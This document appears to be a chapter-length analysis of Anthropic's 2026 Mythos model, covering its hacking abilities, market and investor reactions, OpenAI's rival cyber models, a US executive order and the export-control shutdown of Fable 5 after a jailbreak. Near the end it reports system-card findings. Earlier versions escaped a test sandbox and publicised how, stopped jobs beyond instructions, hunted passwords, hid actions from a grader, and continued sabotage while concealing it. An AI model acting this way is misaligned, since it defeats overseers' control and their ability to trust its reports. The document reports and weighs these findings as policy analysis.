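The official announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave more evidence. In a few weeks, the company said, Mythos had found thousands of flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the developers had since fixed:

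- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times
- a chain of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine

Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes for many of the unfixed flaws. These short codes would let it prove later what it had known, without revealing the flaws to hackers in the meantime. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

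Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for using Mythos in defence. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

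According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, whose team had tested the model, said that other companies would have similar ones in six to 18 months and that the security industry needed to know. In its announcement, Anthropic also called the new hacking abilities a further reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI, so the warning about a dangerous model came with an argument for building stronger ones.

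### What outsiders could confirm

At first, people outside the programme could not check most of this. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, bet that the danger was smaller than Anthropic suggested, and cited Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, in support. A friend of his who works in security complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that Anthropic had not made clear how it found the flaws or how much humans had helped. Critics had said much the same about Anthropic's espionage report five months earlier, but this time other evidence followed fairly soon.

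Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles; before April 2025, no model could solve any. The institute also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no defenders and fewer security tools than a real one, and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would beat a well-defended target. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, but in May a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities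 advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The most careful outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI on 11 June 2026, separates two steps an attacker must complete, finding a flaw and developing an exploit, which is a working way to take advantage of it. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval: three to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, was about three months ahead.

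The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Epoch found that 21 large organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. However, Anthropic had just provided up to $100 million for finding flaws, and a search on that scale with an older model might have found many of the same ones. The start-up AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

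Perhaps the hardest test was curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier scanners.

The outside evidence is strongest for exploitation. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this was also what worried the company most. They published this six weeks after the announcement, which had made equally strong claims about finding flaws and exploiting them. Overall, "criti-hype" describes the case poorly. Anthropic may have overstated how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, but an investor who concluded in April that the model was unusually powerful was right.

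### Security shares in March and April

The quickest reaction to Mythos came in the shares of companies that it might put out of business or help.

On Friday 27 March, after the leak, a fund that holds about 30 security companies fell 4.5 per cent to its lowest close since November 2023, according to Bloomberg figures in VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide*. The S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent, as ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak* (2026) reports. If the fund normally moves in line with the market, then:

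abnormal return = −4.5 − (−1) = −3.5 per cent

With a β of 1.5 the figure would be −3 per cent. Anthropic did not choose the date of the leak, which makes this a cleaner test than most. The shares soon recovered some of the loss, helped in CrowdStrike's case by an analyst's upgrade.

After the official announcement, by contrast, shares in two companies that Anthropic had named as partners initially rose. CrowdStrike gained 6.2 per cent, its best day in more than six months, and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5 per cent, according to Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*. Both fell on Thursday 9 April, along with much of the software industry, although the main market indexes rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* lists falls of 11.8 per cent for the data company Snowflake and 7.9 per cent for ServiceNow, which sells software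 for running businesses.

It is unclear whether Mythos caused the fall on the Thursday, since investors had known about the announcement for two days. A broker had just downgraded the security company Zscaler, one analyst also mentioned worries about private credit, and software shares had been falling all year. A sell-off of the same shares in February is more informative because it involved no alarm about AI risk. On 20 February Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans programs for vulnerabilities, and security shares began falling within minutes, as Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026) describes.

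| | Product launch, 20–24 February | Leak, 27 March | After the announcement, 9 April | Month of May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Down 17% | Down over 5% | Down 7.5% | Up 64% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Down 8.6% | Down over 5% | Down 3.9% | Up 57% |
| Zscaler | Down 11% | Down over 5% | Down 11.4% | Down 32% in one day |

The February figures cover several days of trading, so they aren't strictly comparable with the single-day figures for March and April. Still, the news that Anthropic was moving into the security business was evidently enough to make investors sell these shares, even without a frightening announcement.

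### Lost business or more business

Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, set out the sellers' reasoning in Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). He argued that if Mythos was strong enough to expose years-old flaws, then existing software was weak and AI was making "incredible progress" against the companies that sold it. This is about the clearest example in the nine cases of someone in the markets treating a warning as a sign of capability. But his conclusion was about software companies, and it was a reason to avoid their shares.

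Others thought investors were wrong to sell. The bank Berenberg said, in a note quoted by London South East, that the abilities under discussion were not new in principle and mainly helped developers write safer code. On the day of the March fall, Kumaresan (2026) reported in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* that analysts at Stephens, an investment bank, thought a model like Mythos might increase the threats companies face and leave them needing more protection.

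By May investors had come round to the second view. The security fund rose 37 per cent that month, its biggest monthly rise since its launch in 2019. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities said that people "came to their senses" and saw that Mythos could increase demand for security (Bloomberg, republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Klein also credited strong results in early May from the security company Fortinet, and investors' enthusiasm for nearly anything they thought would gain from AI helped too.

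The recovery looks less dramatic over a longer period. By 2 June the security fund had gained 23 per cent since the start of the year, about the same as the 21 per cent gain in the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly large technology companies. A comparable fund of other software companies was still down 1.3 per cent. More than a third of the companies in the security fund had lost value over the year, and Zscaler fell 32 per cent in a day after a disappointing revenue forecast.

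Customers seem to have changed their minds too. In August CrowdStrike (2026) reported the best quarter in its history, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, said that "the Mythos moment" had persuaded the mass market that AI needs security. Kurtz has a commercial interest in saying so, because CrowdStrike sells security. But if he was even partly right, the alarm increased spending on cyber defence, which was much of what Anthropic had said it wanted.

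### What investors paid for Anthropic

Anthropic's own funding is the more direct test of whether danger attracts investment. In February, before the leak, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and reported run-rate revenue of more than $47 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

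- February: 380 ÷ 14 ≈ 27.1
- May: 965 ÷ 47 ≈ 20.5

The ratio of Anthropic's valuation to its revenue fell by about a quarter from its February level. It would have risen if investors had been paying more for Anthropic because its AI seemed dangerous. At February's ratio, revenue of $47 billion would have made the company worth nearly $1.28 trillion.

A falling ratio doesn't rule out a premium. Investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows, because it has less room to multiply in size, and that decline could mask a small premium. But the ratio had already fallen by about a quarter between September 2025, when it was roughly 37, and February 2026. If Mythos had added much to the price, the decline would probably have slowed or stopped after April, and it did neither.

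OpenAI's funding gives another comparison. On 31 March, a week before the Mythos announcement, OpenAI completed a round at $852 billion. Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026) reports the monthly figure, which comes to $24 billion a year:

OpenAI, March: 852 ÷ 24 = 35.5

OpenAI's $122 billion round closed four days after the Mythos leak hit security shares, but it had been in preparation for months, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI's investors paid considerably more per dollar of revenue than Anthropic's did two months later, without any comparable scare. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised, $35 billion depended on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone.

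If the publicity around Mythos brought in customers for Anthropic's other models, the ratio would miss that effect, because the extra revenue would make the ratio lower. Revenue more than tripled between February and May, but only the organisations in Glasswing could use Mythos, and they started with free credits. Revenue was also growing quickly before the model was publicly known, from about $10 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion six weeks later.

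Investors gave reasons that had little to do with danger. Anthropic's announcement in May quotes four of them, who mention adoption by big companies, the pace of technical progress and the staff's sense of purpose, but not Mythos or hacking. This is weak evidence by itself, because investors would be unlikely to say in a press release that a threat to the world's banks had attracted them. Matt Jacobson of ICONIQ Capital, who had led several investments in Anthropic, gave a fuller account in Semafor's *What's behind Anthropic's $65B raise?* (2026). He said that growth early in the year was already well ahead of expectations, and that his firm's main worry was whether Anthropic could get enough computing power to keep up.

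Mythos probably helped Anthropic's funding a little. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) lists its debut as one source of the company's momentum, alongside a surge in consumer users and the success of Claude Code. But a strong model would have impressed investors anyway. If Anthropic had published the same test scores and sold Mythos as an ordinary product, investors would have learned as much about its abilities, and the company would have had another product to sell.

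### OpenAI's competing model

On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security specialists. Willison (2026) described it in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. One could conclude from the timing that the alarm set off a race.

Most of OpenAI's plan predated the alarm. Since the autumn it had been privately testing an AI tool for finding and fixing flaws, and in February it had started its limited-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. On the day of the Mythos announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small group of companies. Anthropic may have prompted OpenAI to publicise its work sooner, but it can't have given OpenAI the idea.

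The new model was also a smaller advance than its name suggests. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer requests from security specialists and to help them examine compiled programs without the source code, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The successor that followed on 7 May was likewise intended to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The rivalry in those first weeks was largely over who could use existing capabilities and how few requests the models refused.

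OpenAI later caught up with Anthropic on at least one measure of capability. An update to GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Epoch considers the test nearly saturated, so a two-point gap is very little evidence of which model was stronger. The result does suggest that Anthropic's lead was shorter than Graham's six to 18 months. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have taken longer if Anthropic had kept quiet.

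The companies disagreed more about access. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and said it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic had picked about fifty organisations, but later moved towards OpenAI's approach. It added roughly 150 organisations in June, and in October it opened a programme that let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

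### Whether the warning was marketing

In April, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports his argument that fear is probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of one supposedly trustworthy group. He said some of the safety concerns were real, but compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a few chosen customers a shelter for $100 million.

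The $100 million in the comparison was the amount of free use that Anthropic was offering, not a price it was charging. Anthropic did have a product to sell, however, and once the credits ran out, participants would pay five times what it later charged for Claude Opus 4.8. Altman was also poorly placed to complain, even leaving aside what OpenAI had done with GPT-2. On 30 April he confirmed that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-5.5-Cyber only to "critical cyber defenders", as TechCrunch quickly pointed out in *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*.

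Gary Marcus took longer to reach a similar view. In April he suspected hype but still credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint". On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called the sequence "scare, hype, release" and noted that several people at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. He added that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the scare.

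Marcus is right about the dates of the valuation, but revenue had risen more sharply. The criticism of the release is only partly fair. Anthropic said in April that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted to offer models of the same class widely and would first test new safeguards on a weaker model. The release therefore followed the stated plan. The speed was surprising, though, and people who had read in April that the danger was severe could reasonably wonder what had changed in nine weeks.

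Marcus also remarked that the world had not ended, which could mean either that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or that keeping the model away from hackers had worked. GPT-5.5 is a somewhat better test because OpenAI released it publicly in April, and no catastrophe followed. However, Epoch found it much weaker at developing exploits than the version of Mythos that Glasswing's participants were using.

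In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, sympathises with the people who call Anthropic's statements scaremongering, but finds it believable that Mythos was better at exploiting flaws and that the cautious roll-out was justified. His main argument is that Anthropic's safety story is good for business because the company believes it. For example, with Fable 5 Anthropic began to keep all users' data for 30 days, including data from business customers that it had promised not to keep. It said that it needed the data to prevent jailbreaks and wouldn't train on it. Thompson points out that such data is extremely valuable for improving models, and expects that safety may one day become the reason for training on it too.

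Thompson makes the same argument about staff. He says Anthropic can offer researchers both the chance to build something enormously powerful and a reputation for taking the dangers seriously, and that OpenAI has lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic. If he is right, warnings may speed up Anthropic's work by helping it recruit. Thompson gives no figures for this effect, and it wouldn't be visible in share prices or valuation ratios. It could occur even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere.

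The case for holding Mythos back doesn't depend on motives either. Hackers with a model that turns flaws into working attacks can strike before anyone has written and installed the fixes. Epoch concluded that if access were wide, defenders would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and an older model might have found many of these, but the partners were at least looking before the public had access.

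The main disadvantage was to everybody outside the programme. Small companies and public bodies also run old software, but they had to wait two months while Anthropic's chosen partners scanned their own. Many would still have benefited indirectly, because they use operating systems and browsers that the partners maintain.

Marcus concluded in April that a chief executive shouldn't be the one to make this decision, because outsiders can't tell a justified warning from an advertisement. In June, soon after Fable 5 came out, the US government overruled Anthropic with an export restriction.

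## From the Mythos warning to the shutdown of Fable 5, 2026

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, gathered the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew what such models could do to their systems and were preparing for it. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those present.

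News reports called the meeting urgent, but Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, explained that the bankers were already in town for other meetings that day (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). Anthropic had also briefed senior officials before the announcement. That private briefing probably did more than the public warning to bring about the meeting.

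The warning seems to have helped Anthropic with an administration that had been trying to get rid of it. In February the company's talks with the Pentagon collapsed because Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In April Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei to discuss Mythos and other subjects, and by early May officials were pressing to get the model for federal agencies. President Trump told CNBC that he thought they would get along with Anthropic "just fine".

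### Hassett's comparison with drug approval

On 6 May Hassett told Fox Business that the White House was considering an executive order under which companies would release new models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It was unclear whether the tests would be mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). If so, Trump would have been adopting roughly the licensing system that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

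The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, objected that AI models are not drugs. The comparison is fairly weak, because a drug company tests a compound for a particular illness, while people use a language model in ways its developer never thought of. Officials worried about the model's hacking skill but also wanted it for defending their own networks, so a test could measure the skill but could not show whether the model was "safe".

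Officials already had a milder, voluntary arrangement. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Officials were already working on AI policy when the Mythos announcement led them to speed up, so some sort of order might have come without the announcement, though probably later and with less about hacking.

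### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of invited technology executives, but he called off the ceremony that day. He said he disliked parts of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) reported a worry that the order would shrink the American lead over China. Some of the sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the signing was postponed because several chief executives couldn't attend.

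The draft Trump shelved was already voluntary, not a licensing system. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical. The main change cut the government's time with a new model before its release from 90 days to 30. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes this as a likely compromise between security officials and those who feared slowing the industry. Anthropic took 63 days to go from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than the gap between one model and the next.

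The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the full text. Its operative clauses are as follows.

| Section | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and (b) | The Committee on National Security Systems; the Defense Department | Give priority to defending national security and military systems | 30 days |
| 2(c) | The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Issue instructions for defending civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defences, and help local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools | 30 days |
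| 2(d) | The Treasury, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Form a voluntary clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes | 30 days |
| 2(e) | The White House budget office | Look for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | 30 days |
| 2(f) | The federal personnel office | Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |
| 3(a) | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Create classified tests of models' hacking ability and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model" | 60 days |
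| 3(b) | The same agencies | Design a voluntary system for early government access | 60 days |
| 4 | The attorney general | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

Under section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model, and the director of the NSA decides. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release like Project Glasswing, not before the public one. Trump had in effect offered the whole industry Anthropic's method of releasing Mythos, with officials helping to choose the partners.

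Section 2(c) deals with those Glasswing had left out. Under it, organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better tools, including access to covered models where appropriate.

Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden warned clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that a developer that declines to take part may still be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or trusted-partner status. They also thought the voluntary system could become the foundation for firmer oversight.

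### The recall of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 beforehand, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Officials had reason to take the report seriously because Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner.

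At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, noted that AI services don't collect users' nationality at registration and that anyone can disguise their location with commercial software.

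Anthropic and David Sacks gave different accounts of the jailbreak. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, described a flaw that enabled "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or withdraw it, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the flaws the researchers had got the model to find were minor and already known.

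Anthropic later tested its objection. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists as having tried to write the exploit succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

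This is a claim about marginal risk, like the one Zuckerberg made about anthrax in 2023, but it rests on a proper comparison. If Haiku could do the same, the Amazon report had not shown that Fable 5 added any danger. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had much to gain from the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter, but they signed it on 14 June, before Anthropic published these results.

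The results don't fully settle the matter, because a jailbreak is also evidence about the safeguard. Officials could reasonably ask what else the same technique might unlock, particularly after hearing for two months that the underlying model could outdo nearly all human hackers. Anthropic answered that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities. It had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests, so that a small breach would reach only harmless behaviour. That design is sensible, but it may have sounded like an excuse to nervous officials. The April warning had made the consequences of any failure in June more serious for Anthropic.

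### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

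Lutnick cited two provisions. One is a regulation on exports that serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second provision, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries of concern might obtain the models. He didn't mention cybersecurity, and he applied the restriction to all foreign nationals.

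It is legally unclear whether using a model from abroad involves an export, because Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers and sends the user only answers. For foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether a Fable user receives any technology in this sense. The department had written in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and had classed cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

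The government could answer that access does leak technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had often complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the finished product, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that product.

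Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build hacking tools. That would justify banning those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. He also pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

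Members of the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to question this new use of his powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and a legal technology company sued on 23 June. In May 2025 the same administration had scrapped a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, so the list lacked the category that would have fitted best.

### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because only users the government had vetted could access it. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

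Lutnick lifted the restriction on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

The department can reimpose the restriction if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and a large amount of computing power for government research. Much of this extended what the company was already doing.

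The fix was a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, it is hard to see what the shutdown achieved that calling Anthropic and updating the software would not have.

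Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools (its marginal risk), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's account is right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on at least the first two. Had officials agreed on such a scale before June, the dispute could have been about the severity of the finding as well as each side's good faith.

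### OpenAI's model

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, news broke that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term approach to releases. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that the government must first clear its customers (Fortune, 2026).

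CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had a green light for a general release. The release followed on 9 July. A White House official denied any green light, saying that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after going back and forth with the administration, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

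OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks at the government's request, while Anthropic took a product off the market for nearly three weeks under threat of criminal penalties. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated Anthropic's trouble, which makes it harder to believe that the jailbreak was the only motive. But hostility to Anthropic doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon and still had to wait. OpenAI had also been discussing its release with officials since before the Anthropic letter, and it is easier to delay a product before its launch than after.

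### The other warning in the system card

Anthropic's April disclosures about Mythos covered more than hacking. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had published a list of warning signs for loss of control in February, and it found several of them in the model's system card. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that officials should consider both what a criminal might ask of the model and what the model might do when it has a hard goal, some independence and imperfect restraints.

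Their evidence came mostly from earlier internal versions. One escaped a restricted test environment and then, without being told to, posted details of how it had escaped on public websites. Another, told to end one evaluation job, shut down others as well. Some searched for passwords or tried to cover up what they had done. During one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from the system grading it, and left that reasoning out of its written notes. Anthropic's researchers found this reasoning by examining the model's internal activity.

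Mythos also privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, and more often in scenarios about shutdown or highly independent work. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute never saw the model begin sabotage by itself. But when its researchers started the model partway through sabotage, it carried on about twice as often as its predecessors had, and usually concealed it.

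Anthropic called the final version "greatly improved" but did not think that reckless and deceptive behaviour had entirely gone. It rated the risk of serious harm from the model's own misconduct as very low but higher than for earlier models. To explain this, it compared the model to an expert mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would because the expert takes them up harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili disliked the analogy because climbers choose to climb. They compared people to passengers on a plane whose engine is the AI.

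None of this is in Trump's order. A model becomes a covered frontier model only through its hacking ability, so one that deceived its operators but hacked poorly would not qualify. The order requires the agencies in charge to measure what a model can do to a computer system, but not to examine how it behaves when someone tries to stop it. Section 4 mentions AI agents only as tools that criminals use. Lutnick's June terms are a little broader, since "security risks" could include a model's own conduct, but the stated reason for his restriction was foreign military intelligence.

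This mostly doesn't count as policy displacement under the definition used for the other cases. Anthropic presented Mythos to the public as a hacking danger, and Trump signed an order about hacking. The company had publicized Glasswing and left the findings on the model's conduct to the system card, so if officials took up only half of the warning, it was the half Anthropic had emphasized.

There is also a good case for dealing with hacking first. Mythos had found flaws in software that hospitals and banks were using at the time, and Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models soon. The familiar remedy is to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed, and the government already has agencies that do this. Nobody had an agreed remedy for a model that hides its reasoning. Better computer security would also help somewhat against loss of control, since an AI system that escaped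 its operators would probably have to break into other people's computers to do much damage.

That case justifies the order's priorities better than it justifies leaving out tests of how models behave. The government was going to have up to 30 days with each of the most capable hacking models, whose misconduct would do the most harm. It could have used some of that time to test their behaviour, as the British institute had already done with Mythos. Tech Policy Press made the related complaint that a model the NSA has evaluated in secret has become part of one country's intelligence apparatus but has not passed a safety review. Anthropic had noticed the worst behaviour only after its staff began using the model, so Verma and Tkeshelashvili wanted continued monitoring and renewed authorisation after release, neither of which the order provides for.

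The most likely reason for the omission is who wrote and received the instructions. Bessent had led the response since the meeting with the bankers, and a Treasury worried about banks was likely to ask about break-ins. The Treasury was also given the clearinghouse, and CSIS notes that much of the government's technical expertise in cybersecurity is in departments that have only a consulting role there.

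The restriction of 12 June fits the description of displacement much better. A safeguard had failed, and it would fail for anyone who knew the technique, but Lutnick's rule restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while a Canadian nurse lost access to the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions reports that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak. That would make the choice of export law less odd, but the reports rest on anonymous sources.

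### Light touch or licensing

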